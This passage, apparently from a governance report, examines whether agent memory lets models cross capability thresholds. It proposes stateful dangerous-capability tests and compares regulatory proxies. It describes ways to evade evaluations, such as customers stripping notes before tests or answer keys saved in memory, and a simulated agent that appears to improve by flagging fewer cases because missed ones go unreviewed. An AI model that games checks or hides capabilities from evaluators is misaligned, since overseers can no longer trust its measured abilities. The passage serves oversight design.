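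These results come from one run per model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain averaged only 2.0 points over three runs. They are also weaker evidence against the filter than they seem. The owner of a strong agent can turn its memory off, and Opus 4.8 without memory still solved far more problems than any of the three weaker models did with memory.

The similarly named *MemoryTax* (2026) describes memory as a costly patch for a weak model. On its benchmark of questions about long conversations, GPT-4o-mini scored 78% with Mem0 and 74% with the whole conversation in context. GPT-6 Luna scored 80% with Mem0 and 92% with the whole conversation, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95% both ways. But these results compare two ways of giving a model its history, so they don't show that strong models gain less from having a history at all.

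Another result in the same paper suggests the opposite. Claude Code scored 29% when it ran on GPT-4o-mini, which almost never opened the file containing the conversation, and 97% when it ran on Opus 5.5. The questions are about particular conversations, so most of that improvement must come from reading the file. A strong model may have little need for an elaborate memory system because it uses plain files so well.

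Memory also seems to help only models above a minimum level of ability. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), Gemma-4-31B was too weak to apply the stored guidelines and gained nothing overall. GPT-5.5 improved from 92.3 to 95.2 with all 207 of its own guidelines, while a weak model did best with a selection of about 29. Capable models improved most on tasks of medium difficulty. The weak model still could not do the hardest tasks, although Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 73.3 to 83.1 on a difficult set. The paper concludes that memory helps a model succeed at tasks it would otherwise narrowly fail, but not at tasks it cannot do at all.

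A weak model can partly overcome this limit by using notes from a stronger one. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) gave small models the experience that larger models had collected in a simulated kitchen. Success rose by 15 points for Qwen3-30B and by 7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but the small models never completed two of the tasks with any method tested. This kind of transfer may matter more to regulators than what a weak model learns by itself, because it could carry knowledge from a model above the compute threshold to one below it.

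These experiments don't test the filter directly, because they group models as weak or strong by their scores without memory rather than by training compute, and they don't concentrate on models just below 10²⁵ FLOP. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would need a compute-equivalent gain of only 1.25 to match one trained with 10²⁵, while a model trained with 10²³ would need a gain of 100. Memory could easily provide a gain of 1.25 on some tasks, but these results don't suggest that it could provide a gain of 100 across a wide range of work.

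The evidence therefore supports Heim and Koessler fairly well on general ability. Memory rarely lets a much weaker model overtake a strong one across many tasks, and the strong model can usually be given a memory too. The objection is more convincing for specialised work, where SAGE let a smaller model beat a much larger one that had no experience of the chip. Davidson and colleagues warn that improvement in one narrow field could be dangerous if the field itself is. A filter based on general ability could miss a modest model with an excellent store of knowledge about such a field.

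*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ because it uses 10,000 times as much compute to answer. The paper proposes a second, lower threshold for models whose training prepares them to benefit from using a lot of compute to answer. A regulator could set a similar threshold for models trained to write and use notes. This would cover more of the models that can gain from memory, but it still wouldn't show which users had built a dangerous memory store.

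### Crossing a danger threshold

These experiments measure success at programming, office work, games and similar tasks. None shows stored experience alone moving a model past a recognised danger threshold, such as a developer's limit for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. To show that, an evaluator would have to test a model with and without its memory, keeping the weights, tools and effort per task the same, and find that it exceeds the threshold only with its memory.

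Davidson and colleagues describe two early agents that came closer to dangerous work. One researched a person online and drafted a personalised phishing email, though it made several critical mistakes. The other used GPT-4 and laboratory hardware to synthesise chemicals, after searching the web and reading the equipment's documentation. In both cases the model, the tools and the retrieved text contributed, so we can't tell from these results what experience from earlier tasks could add.

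Memory could still matter a great deal to a model close to a threshold. Davidson and colleagues describe a rule that Anthropic used in 2023, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in at least 10% of its attempts, and met the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. Suppose a model passes 9 of 20 tasks and succeeds in 8% of its attempts at two others. If notes raised its success rate on those two to 12%, it would pass 11 tasks and cross the threshold with little change in its general ability. If it had instead never succeeded at any of the other 11 tasks, the same notes would probably leave it at 9.

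## Capability tests of the model and its memory together

Testing an agent with its notes in place is the most direct way to find out whether those notes can take the model past a danger threshold while its training compute stays the same. Developers already run dangerous-capability tests, such as asking a model to break into a practice network. A stateful version would run the same tests on the model, harness and memory together.

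### A workable protocol

An evaluator could proceed in six steps:

1. Record the versions of the model and harness, the tools the agent can use, and the effort it may spend on each task. These stay the same throughout, so a better tool or a larger budget can't explain a difference in score.
2. Copy the agent's whole memory, including search indexes, saved files and transcripts of past sessions as well as notes and skills.
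3. Choose held-out tasks, which the agent has never attempted and whose solutions aren't in the store. Other knowledge of the subject stays in, because the test is meant to measure its effect.
4. Run each task several times with the memory and several times with it wiped. Restore the copy before every attempt, so that the agent can't learn from one test task and use the lesson on the next.
5. Compare the higher of the two scores with the limit, and record the gain. The higher score matters because memory sometimes does harm, and the agent's owner can turn it off.
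6. Repeat the test after a set amount of use or a large change to the store. The trigger might be three months of work, a doubling of the number of entries, or the import of another agent's skill library.

Much of the software for this exists. *SCLATE* describes a system, built at Apple, that saves and restores an agent's files and memory databases between sessions. Its simulated clock skips idle time but still runs overnight jobs, such as consolidation, at the right simulated hour. A schedule of 30 workdays took a median of 5.9 hours to run, so an evaluator could build up a month of memory in an afternoon. The system also keeps the answers where the agent can't read them, which is especially important in memory tests because an agent that found an answer key could save it and spoil every later test.

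The same experiments show that an evaluator can easily wipe too little of an agent's memory. In the runs labelled as having no memory, the agents had lost their notes but could still search transcripts of earlier sessions. Gemini 3.7 Flash used 7.6% of its tool calls for such searches, while no other model used more than 1.6%. It also had the highest score without memory, 63.9% in Claude Code, where the next best model scored 52.0%. An evaluator who took 63.9% as the stateless score would probably underestimate how much Gemini gained from experience.

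### How a system could pass without its memory and fail with it

Suppose a developer sets a limit of 50% success on cyberattack tasks. A company's agent attempts 60 held-out tasks five times each, with and without its memory. The figures in this example are invented.

| Time of test | Entries in memory | Score, memory wiped | Score, memory present | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of use | 0 | 38% | 38% | 0 points |
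| After 3 months | 900 | 38% | 46% | 8 points |
| After 6 months | 1,900 | 39% | 54% | 15 points |

Someone who tested only the model would find no new capability after six months, because the one-point change is within chance variation. When tested with its memory, the agent exceeds the limit. Its gain is about a quarter of its headroom, close to the best average on Continual Learning Bench.

Sampling error makes the decision harder. If all 300 attempts in each condition were independent, each score would have a 95% margin of error of about 5.6 points. The wiped agent's score at six months could then be at most about 44.5%, which is well below the limit. But the three-month score with memory could be as high as 51.6%, so the agent might already have crossed the limit by then.

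One answer is to put the burden of proof on the developer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company would act as though a model had passed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. By that rule, the invented agent would need stronger safeguards at three months.

Repeated attempts at one task also tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the agent solves each task either every time or never, and the test yields only 60 independent results. The margin of error is then about 12 points, too wide to clear even the agent with its memory wiped. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore usually add new tasks before adding attempts. The gain from memory is easier to measure than either score, because both conditions use the same tasks and a hard task is hard in both.

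Real experiments have the same problem. *SCLATE* trained a small model in six set-ups, and accuracy on held-out days rose by 7.6 points in two of them. Only one of these gains was statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.039, compared with p = 0.17 for the other).

### The European code of practice

Providers of models with systemic risk can show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its safety and security chapter applies to models, not AI systems, but the chapter's preamble says providers should take account of the system architecture, other software and computing resources that people can be expected to use with a model. This surely includes agent memory that the provider sells. A provider that runs its own AI systems must also monitor the model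 as part of those systems, which would include an agent service with built-in memory.

Providers must elicit a model's capabilities with methods that match both what likely attackers can do and how the providers expect people to use the model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the code's examples, which include tools, fine-tuning, more compute per task and scaffolding (also called a harness). Accumulated memory isn't listed, but it fits the rule if customers normally run the model with it.

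The code requires providers to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they define and justify. Samwald and colleagues suggest defining these by time, training compute, user access, inference compute or "affordances", roughly what a model's tools and access allow it to do. A provider could add the growth of its customers' memory stores to that list. Providers carry out the full risk assessment before release and again when the conditions for updating their report to the EU's AI Office are met.

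In that report, the provider has to explain why the model's risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold. If the provider tested the model only with empty memory, months of accumulated memory would be an obvious condition to name. The provider must also leave a safety margin for later improvements in capability and for capabilities that its tests failed to reveal. These requirements give officials good grounds to ask about memory, but the code doesn't require providers to test the model both with and without it.

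### Company frameworks

OpenAI's policy for severe risks is its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025). According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI regards a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and plans to combine automated tests with less frequent, more thorough ones. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI explains that better reasoning lets it improve models "sometimes without major new training runs", so it needs tests that can keep up. Memory can also improve a model without a new training run, so tests need to keep up with changes in memory too.

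OpenAI already considers a model's tools when it judges some abilities. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity because the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". A store of attack procedures could reasonably count as one of those tools. In August, OpenAI had announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023 according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The rewrite would be a good time to decide whether tests should include accumulated memory.

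Anthropic and Google DeepMind both initially scheduled evaluations based partly on effective compute, a measure that converts better algorithms into an equivalent amount of extra training compute. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

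Anthropic's version from October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, including better prompts and agent harnesses. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. The same difficulty makes compute-equivalent gains unreliable for memory.

The interval was originally three months, and Anthropic's policy updates page (2026) gives some of the reasons for extending it. One round of tests finished three days late, though the delay improved elicitation, and some tests had left out basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers. A short interval can therefore lead to frequent tests that underestimate the model's capabilities.

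Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this trigger with Risk Reports. Under the July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a report covering all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

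The regular reports suit memory in one respect, because Anthropic must reconsider a released model even if its weights haven't changed. But the policy doesn't specify which evaluations the company will use. The conditions for a separate analysis also concern models that Anthropic deploys, so growth in one customer's memory store wouldn't trigger a separate analysis.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow. By that standard, a promise to test every customer's memory would be worth little unless the company could access those memories.

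### Stores that developers cannot see

How much of an agent's memory a developer can see depends on where the agent runs. If the developer hosts the store, as Anthropic does for its managed agents, it could copy the store for testing where its contracts and privacy law allow. If the customer keeps the store and calls the model over the internet, the developer receives only the notes that the harness retrieves for each request. If the customer has downloaded the weights and runs everything itself, the developer sees none of the memory.

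Customers could run the tests themselves and report only the scores. This would keep their notes private, but the developer would have to give dangerous-capability tasks to thousands of companies. The tasks would soon leak, and some would be hazardous to publish. An independent evaluator could instead bring the tasks to the customer in a sealed environment, copy the customer's memory store into it, and delete the tasks and the copy afterwards. The customer would learn only the result, and the developer wouldn't see the notes.

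Neither arrangement helps with a customer who wants to deceive the evaluator. They could remove the most useful notes before the test and put them back later. The evaluator could compare the copied store with the one in use at random times, but would need continuing access. A criminal group running a downloaded model wouldn't agree to any of this. Tests of private stores are therefore most useful for companies that create a dangerous ability by accident, like the pharmaceutical company in Wilf-Townsend's example.

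### One system for every customer

A developer with 10,000 business customers could have 10,000 different systems to test. Suppose each attempt at a task costs $10, another invented figure. The test in the earlier example takes 600 attempts, half of them with the memory wiped. The developer needs to run that half only once for all customers who use the same model, harness and tools, because their agents are identical without memory. The other 300 attempts would cost $3,000 per customer, so testing all 10,000 systems four times a year would cost $120 million.

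Random sampling would save money but could easily miss dangerous stores. If one store in 1,000 exceeds the limit, a random sample of 300 has about a 74% chance of containing no such store. A sample would need about 3,000 stores to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Evaluators would do better to start with stores that belong to customers in sensitive fields or that are growing or changing quickly. They could then use a short automated test to decide which of these stores need the full protocol.

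Companies accept large continuing costs for safety when they consider a danger serious. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its compute costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But that monitoring covers OpenAI's own systems, whereas stateful testing would also need OpenAI's customers to cooperate.

Customers may also install different memory systems. In *SCLATE*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.6% in Claude Code without memory, 60.4% with the harness's own memory and 74.0% with an added system called Hindsight. In another harness, Hermes, adding Hindsight lowered the same model's score from 64.2% to 61.9%. A developer can't assume that a safe result with its own memory product will hold for a customer who installs another.

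### Behaviour that changes in long sessions

Even a test with the full store may mislead if every task begins in a new session. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) reports on work by Froger and colleagues, who turned two standard benchmarks into sequences of tasks without resetting between them. Agents that did well on separate tasks became less reliable as files, conversation history and earlier mistakes accumulated.

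This may make a fresh-session test overstate the risk of misuse, since a long attack would give the agent more chances to make mistakes. The same test may understate the risk of accidents, because it would miss failures like the one in Du's example, where repeated summaries drop a safety instruction.

An evaluator can cover both cases by starting some attempts in a new session and others from a copy of a long one, with its context and files restored. This would cost more, and the results would probably vary more between runs. Froger and colleagues also found that training on sequences of tasks made agents more reliable. A new model could therefore behave quite differently with an old store, which is a good reason to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

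### A store built to be as capable as possible

A developer could avoid many of these difficulties by building the most dangerous memory store it can and testing the model with it before release. This would not require access to any customer's notes.

The developer would first decide which attacker to imitate and how much time, money and expertise that attacker has. Its agents would practise on related tasks with full feedback, while a stronger model and human specialists corrected the notes. The developer would build several memory stores, since designs differ greatly and a larger store isn't always better. It would choose the best one on a separate set of practice tasks, then use the held-out tasks for the final test.

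Earlier experiments give good reason to think that testing a model with deliberately built memory would reveal more capability than ordinary use does. Guidance on what to save made GLM-5.3 Flash's memory far more useful in Continual-ARC, and weaker models did better with GLM-5.2's chip-programming memory than with their own. A test that used whatever notes an agent happened to keep could therefore greatly underestimate what a determined user could achieve.

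The idea also extends Anthropic's 2025 policy, which required tests to consider resources available to a realistic attacker, such as expert prompts and agent harnesses. The policy also included a safety margin in case someone stole a model, or modified it through Anthropic's fine-tuning service, in the months after testing. A store of expert notes takes less computing equipment to create than a fine-tuned model, so a realistic attacker could probably build one too.

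If the model stayed well below the limit even with the purpose-built store, the developer could reasonably skip testing most customers' stores in that field. If it exceeded the limit, the developer would know before release that it needed to add safeguards to the model or restrict long-term memory. In the invented example, the developer would have found the problem six months earlier if a purpose-built store had brought the agent to 57% at the start.

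The result would be an upper estimate for ordinary memory stores, not a maximum. Yu and colleagues' proof suggests that no efficient method can always find the best text to give a model, and someone may invent a better memory system. A customer may also have information the developer lacks, such as unpublished laboratory results. The developer would still need a safety margin and have to repeat the test as memory methods improved.

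The test could also lead evaluators to attribute the specialists' knowledge to the model. They can check for this by giving the same notes to a much weaker model, or to people working without AI. If the weaker model or the people do as well as the tested model, most of the danger comes from the notes. Samwald and colleagues already include human uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to what people can do, among the methods providers may use.

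The purpose-built store would itself be dangerous, because anyone who copied it could use it with other models. The developer would need to protect it about as carefully as the model's weights. Deleting it after the test would be safer, but the developer would then have to build another to test the next model.

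## Use, company size, change records and incidents as proxies

Testing every agent with its notes in place would be expensive and require access to customers' agent memories. Regulators could test only a few systems if they had an easier measurement for choosing them. Companies already collect some possible measurements, such as tokens processed, users and revenue. Regulators could also require new records of what agents store, or rely on reports of accidents and misuse. None of these measures ability directly, so each is useful as an early warning only if it changes when memory makes an agent more capable.

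### Computation spent in use

Caputo discusses counting all the compute that goes into developing and running a model. Cloud companies would report customers whose use of a model passed a threshold set relative to its training compute, unless the customer was trusted or authorised. Officials could then investigate what the compute was for.

Much of the data already exists. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all count the tokens in each request and can trace requests to an account. A regulator could therefore learn of heavy use soon after it began.

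But heavy use is a poor sign of learning. The agent in the earlier 70-billion-parameter example would take 45 years to use as much compute as training its model did. A threshold low enough to catch it would also catch a translation service of the same size that has no memory. Chip-level monitoring can currently distinguish training from ordinary use, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but it wouldn't help either, because reading and writing notes are both ordinary use.

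*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined score, the weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute, and describes it as imperfect. Memory can move this score in the wrong direction. If notes let an agent do the same work with a third of the inference compute, and the two terms have equal weight, the agent's score falls by as much as if its model had been trained with a third of the compute.

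Compute per completed task might be more informative. If it falls steadily while the model and the kind of work stay the same, the agent is probably reusing what it has learned. But providers see requests rather than tasks, and they would miss an agent that uses its notes to attempt harder work with the same compute.

A customer who wants to avoid notice can spread requests over several accounts, or run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no cloud company measures its use. The main objection to monitoring honest customers is privacy. Caputo accepts that this monitoring would be more intrusive than checking for large training runs, because officials would have to learn something about each use. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that some customers can arrange for it to keep none. To trace how an agent had developed over six months,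 investigators would need the logs kept for much longer.

### Users and agents

The number of users indicates how many people a system could affect. The EU's AI Act already uses such a count in Annex XIII, which presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A company that hosts its own model can produce this figure with almost no effort.

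The number of users doesn't show what any agent has learned. A million people may each use an agent that starts afresh every day, while one laboratory has a single agent with two years of notes. Counting the agents that share a memory would be more useful, because each adds experience to the store and can use what the others have learned.

Agent counts are easy to manipulate, though. One agent can start dozens of helpers, and a company can replace a hundred agents with one that handles a hundred jobs in parallel. Nobody has a reliable count for an open-weight model, since it's impossible to tell from downloads how many copies are running or what memories they use.

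### Revenue and research spending

California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue test applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. It therefore spares smaller developers some duties but doesn't bring in any company that the compute test misses.

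Some scholars would regulate companies instead of models. Once a company's revenue or research spending passed a threshold, the law would govern how it develops, tests and releases all its AI products. One advantage is that the rules would still apply if a large developer added memory consolidation to an existing agent service without releasing a new model. Research spending would give earlier warning than revenue, because a laboratory may spend heavily for years before it sells much.

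Wilf-Townsend objects that rules about a developer's conduct are less effective if important changes happen after release, in the hands of users. He suggests that regulators might respond by controlling how developers allow their models to change. For example, regulators could require a developer to keep earlier versions of each memory store, or restrict the sharing of stores between customers.

That would work only where the developer runs the memory. A firm of twelve people could download an open-weight model and have it practise a specialised job. At the $2.17 per task that Song and colleagues report for Hippo, the firm could build a memory from 10,000 tasks for less than $22,000. No plausible threshold for revenue or research spending would catch this firm. A revenue threshold without a compute condition would instead catch large banks and retailers that merely use agents, and a threshold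 low enough to reach the small firm would cover a large part of the economy.

Companies could also split into smaller ones to stay below a threshold, though SB 53 partly prevents this by counting affiliates. Research spending is easier to disguise, because a company has some freedom to decide which costs to call research.

### The size and movement of memory stores

A regulator could instead ask about the memories themselves, starting with their size, which is simple to measure but often misleading. Claude Fable 5 won more Pokémon badges with 10 files than an older model did with 413, and Hippo's 83 entries supported better work than ReasoningBank's 665. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) treats the central problem as how a memory should change over time, including what to keep, combine, revise and forget.

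A limit on memory size would therefore catch agents that keep large numbers of notes but miss agents that consolidate theirs well. It would also catch a company that attaches its document archive to an agent that has learned nothing. An owner could get below the limit by having the model condense its notes, which might also make the agent more capable.

The rate at which memory changes has similar faults as a proxy. An agent that logs every step changes its memory constantly, perhaps without benefit, whereas correcting one note about a building was enough to get Claude through Mt. Moon. Sharing is probably the most useful thing to record, because an agent that imports another's skill library can quickly gain abilities without any experience of its own. A rule could require a notice whenever someone copies a large store to another organisation.

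Regulators may have trouble getting these figures. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) finds that agents' memories are often private to one harness, are hard to inspect and lack clear rules for keeping or deleting entries. It proposes a separate memory layer that several agents can use, with records of where each entry came from and who may read it. Such a layer would make reporting much easier. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), by contrast, describes a system built on the principle "rent the LLM, own the memory". The memory store can stay on the user's computer, so the model's supplier has little to report.

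Local storage also protects privacy, which is the strongest objection to collecting memories for oversight. Notes may contain medical details, trade secrets or remarks about colleagues. *What should AI forget?* (2026) points out that general transparency rules don't settle what an assistant should be allowed to remember, and calls for protection at the boundary of the memory. A company could report only the number of entries, the connected agents and the date of the last consolidation, but this information wouldn't distinguish an agent that had learned bookkeeping from one that had learned to break into networks.

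### Versioned change records

A versioned change record keeps the old and new versions of whatever changed, the reason for the change, the test results and the person or process that approved it. *Mi-Memory* (2026) applies this to the rules that decide what a memory system saves and retrieves. Each change gets a version number, a test against fixed evidence and a record that lets the owner undo it. People decide what may change, and an automated search looks for improvements only within those limits.

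Most companies could easily record changes to such rules. Recording every change to the notes would produce far more material, since an agent that answers 270,000 questions a day could write as many entries. Nobody would read them all, but the record would still be useful when something went wrong, or when an evaluator wanted to test the agent as it was on an earlier date.

A dishonest owner might alter the record. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, uses a hash chain to make this harder. Each record includes a short code calculated from the record before it, so deleting or reordering records breaks the chain. The owner can still make a false entry, and someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain unless an outsider holds a copy of an earlier code.

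Even an accurate log isn't enough to fully explain an agent's behavior. Akhtyamov notes that the company hosting the model may change it while the customer's files stay the same, and he suggests asking the agent a fixed set of questions to detect this. In a report, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) similarly considers comparing a model's answers before and after a modification to help decide whether it has become a new model under the AI Act. An owner could use the same method after a large consolidation, though different answers wouldn't by themselves show that the agent had become more dangerous.

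### The EU rule on systems that continue to learn

Change records become more useful if a regulator has agreed in advance which changes are acceptable. The EU's AI Act allows this for high-risk AI systems, which include those used for hiring and credit scoring. Such a system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. After a "substantial modification", it is legally a new system and needs a new assessment. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

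For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) adds that changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. According to Schnurr, the changes must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. The exemption could spare a provider much delay, because a new assessment also means waiting for a new certificate, as *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) points out.

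It is unclear whether an agent that keeps notes "continues to learn". *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that it does not, because its weights are frozen. But the European Commission's *Recital 128* describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits an agent whose notes change how it queries a database.

The dispute may matter less than it seems, because the definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes that the first assessment foresaw. Under either reading, a provider could plan for the growth of a memory, and if it didn't, changes in the agent's behaviour could require a new assessment. *Update Opacity* (2026) also treats important changes to a system's data as a possible reason for reassessment, and notes could reasonably count as data.

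To apply the rule, someone must decide which files belong to the system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that substantial modification cannot be measured without a defined boundary around an agent's changing state. For memory, the provider could list the notes, indexes and transcripts that the assessment covers.

A provider's legal duties may fall on the customer. Schnurr explains that a third party who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. If an employer's hiring agent gradually learned to judge applicants in an unplanned way, the employer might therefore take on these duties without noticing, although it is debatable whether the employer would count as having modified the system.

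Approval of one system may also miss its effects on others. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software that estimates the risk of surgery, and other systems use its estimates to advise on anaesthesia and set alarm thresholds. An approved update improves the estimates for elderly patients, but the other systems may perform worse because they were designed around the old estimates. Agents that share a memory depend on one another in a similar way.

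### A change plan, step by step

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more detailed rules for medical software. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker of an AI-enabled device describes future changes as part of its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each. For example, the maker of software that reads brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner.

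In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The method section covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. According to RegDesk, which reports on medical device rules, an earlier draft also required the plan to specify whether software would make the changes automatically or a person would be involved. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

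Akhtyamov's design is close to such a plan for an agent with fixed weights, although he wrote it with the EU rule in mind. The agent screens alerts about people and the companies they own as part of a lending process. For example, it flags a case if the person appears on an official list and owns at least 25% of a company. When a regulator reinterprets a screening rule like this, the agent has to adapt.

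The agent may make only three kinds of change: moving the ownership threshold in fixed steps, adding or removing one type of alert, and replacing one way of calculating ownership with another from a small library. An examiner could therefore read the complete list of permitted changes before the agent goes into use.

A gate tests each proposed change on 8,050 past cases. To pass, the change must produce a statistically significant fall in the type of error that prompted it, and it may make at most 0.5% of previously correct decisions wrong. The gate logs its decision before any change takes effect.

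In Akhtyamov's simulation, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposals over 90 runs, and none of the admitted changes increased errors on a separate set of past cases. He then replaced the gate with a simpler check that accepted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent work. This check admitted 550 changes, of which 309 were harmful.

The simpler check failed because analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones. They saw the false alarms but not most of the missed cases, so the agent could appear to improve by flagging less. In one group of runs, it ended up missing an average of 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged. A memory agent that learns mainly from complaints could go wrong in the same way.

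The gate also rejected correct changes. When Akhtyamov left the past cases labelled under the old rule, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, 470 of which were exactly the correct change. Someone therefore has to write the new rule as a program and relabel the cases before the agent can adapt. In the hardest version of one rule change, the 0.5% limit also blocked the correct solution in half the runs.

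These results support the general idea of a gate more than this particular gate. The simulated agent followed fixed rules, a random search proposed the changes, and the library already contained the right answer. The separate set of cases came from the same stream as the gate's cases, so the absence of harmful changes is weak evidence, as Akhtyamov acknowledges. He also had no data to check for discrimination, which a real impact assessment for lending would need.

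### Could a general agent have such a plan?

A general agent would fit this kind of plan badly because it may write notes on any subject, whereas the credit agent makes one type of decision. The FDA asks whether planned changes are specific enough, according to a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, on draft guidance for all medical devices. Nobody could list an office assistant's future notes that precisely. Approving broad kinds of notes wouldn't solve the problem, because instructions for finding weaknesses in a network can be used to repair or attack it.

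The gate would also be hard to build and use a lot of compute. A general agent has no set of past cases with known answers that covers all its work. Even for the credit agent, if a language model used 10,000 tokens per case, testing one proposal would take about 80 million tokens, and testing the 83 proposals in an average run would take roughly 6.7 billion.

In the EU, the rule on continued learning may not apply to such an agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents are not necessarily high-risk systems. General-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so Schnurr finds no agreed baseline for judging their changes. A company that turned a general assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system, but because of the new purpose, not because of anything the agent had learned.

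A looser plan might still be worthwhile. It could specify which sources a general agent may learn from, who may share its memory, which subjects it may not store, and how far its scores on dangerous tasks may rise before learning must stop. Checking the last limit would require stateful tests, which the plan could schedule but not replace. The provider would also have a reason to set limits so broad that almost nothing fell outside them.

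The approach is much more promising for narrow agents in regulated work. It can also cover the twelve-person firm that other measures miss, because the EU's high-risk rules depend on a system's purpose. If the firm sold an agent for scoring loan applicants, its size and its model's training compute would not exempt it. But the firm could build a store of attack procedures for its own use without coming under these rules.

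### Incident reports

Incident reports cover harm caused by an agent whether the ability behind it came from the weights, the harness or the notes. Watson (2025), in *Beyond Compute*, recommends investigating incidents and near misses to find their causes and any gaps in the rules.

An agent's memory may contain the explanation for an incident, but the agent could rewrite that memory during the same night's consolidation. The company should therefore copy the whole memory store as soon as it discovers an incident. Investigators could then repeat the task with and without the stored notes to see whether the notes contributed.

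Incident reports come late, which may be acceptable for an accident that costs a company some money but not for a biological attack. Near misses give earlier warning, but only if people notice and report them. Companies may classify failures narrowly to protect their reputations, and criminals who succeed won't report what they did.

The EU's AI Act and SB 53 also leave a gap, because their reporting duties for large models apply to the developer, not to a small firm that runs an open-weight model, and the developer may never learn what the firm's agent did. Extending the duty to everyone who uses an agent would close this gap, but officials could receive too many reports of minor errors unless the law clearly defined how serious an error must be to require a report.

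### The proxies side by side

Combining many proxies into one score would not remove these weaknesses. Watson proposes a weighted total of 13 factors, in which training compute counts for 7%, compute in use for 9%, and scaffolding and tool use for 4%. If memory raised an agent's scaffolding score from 0 to 10, the total would rise by only 0.4 points out of 10. The proxies are easier to use separately, because they become available at different times and to different people.

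| Proxy | Timing | Who can observe it | Memory-based growth it covers | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in use | Soon after heavy use begins | Cloud companies, but not if the model runs locally | Very little, and it may fall as the agent learns | Low for totals, high for privacy if officials investigate uses |
| Users and agents | As a service spreads | The company hosting the service | Little, unless the count shows which agents share a memory | Low |
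| Revenue or research spending | Usually once a year | The company and its auditors | Memory products run by large developers | High, but for few companies |
| Size of the store | When it passes a set limit | Whoever runs the memory | Large stores, including useless ones | Low |
| Sharing and rate of change | When someone copies or heavily revises a store | Whoever runs the memory | Transfers and consolidation, but not their effect on ability | Moderate, with some loss of privacy |
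| Versioned change records | On inspection or after an incident | The owner, and a regulator on request | Every recorded change, but not its effect on ability | Moderate, or very high if people review every note |
| Approved change plans | Before release, and when a change goes beyond the plan | The provider and the regulator | Planned changes in narrow, regulated work | High at first, then lower for each change |
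| Incident reports | After harm or a near miss | Users, victims and sometimes the developer | Any growth that causes a problem someone notices and reports | Low until an incident, unless minor errors count |
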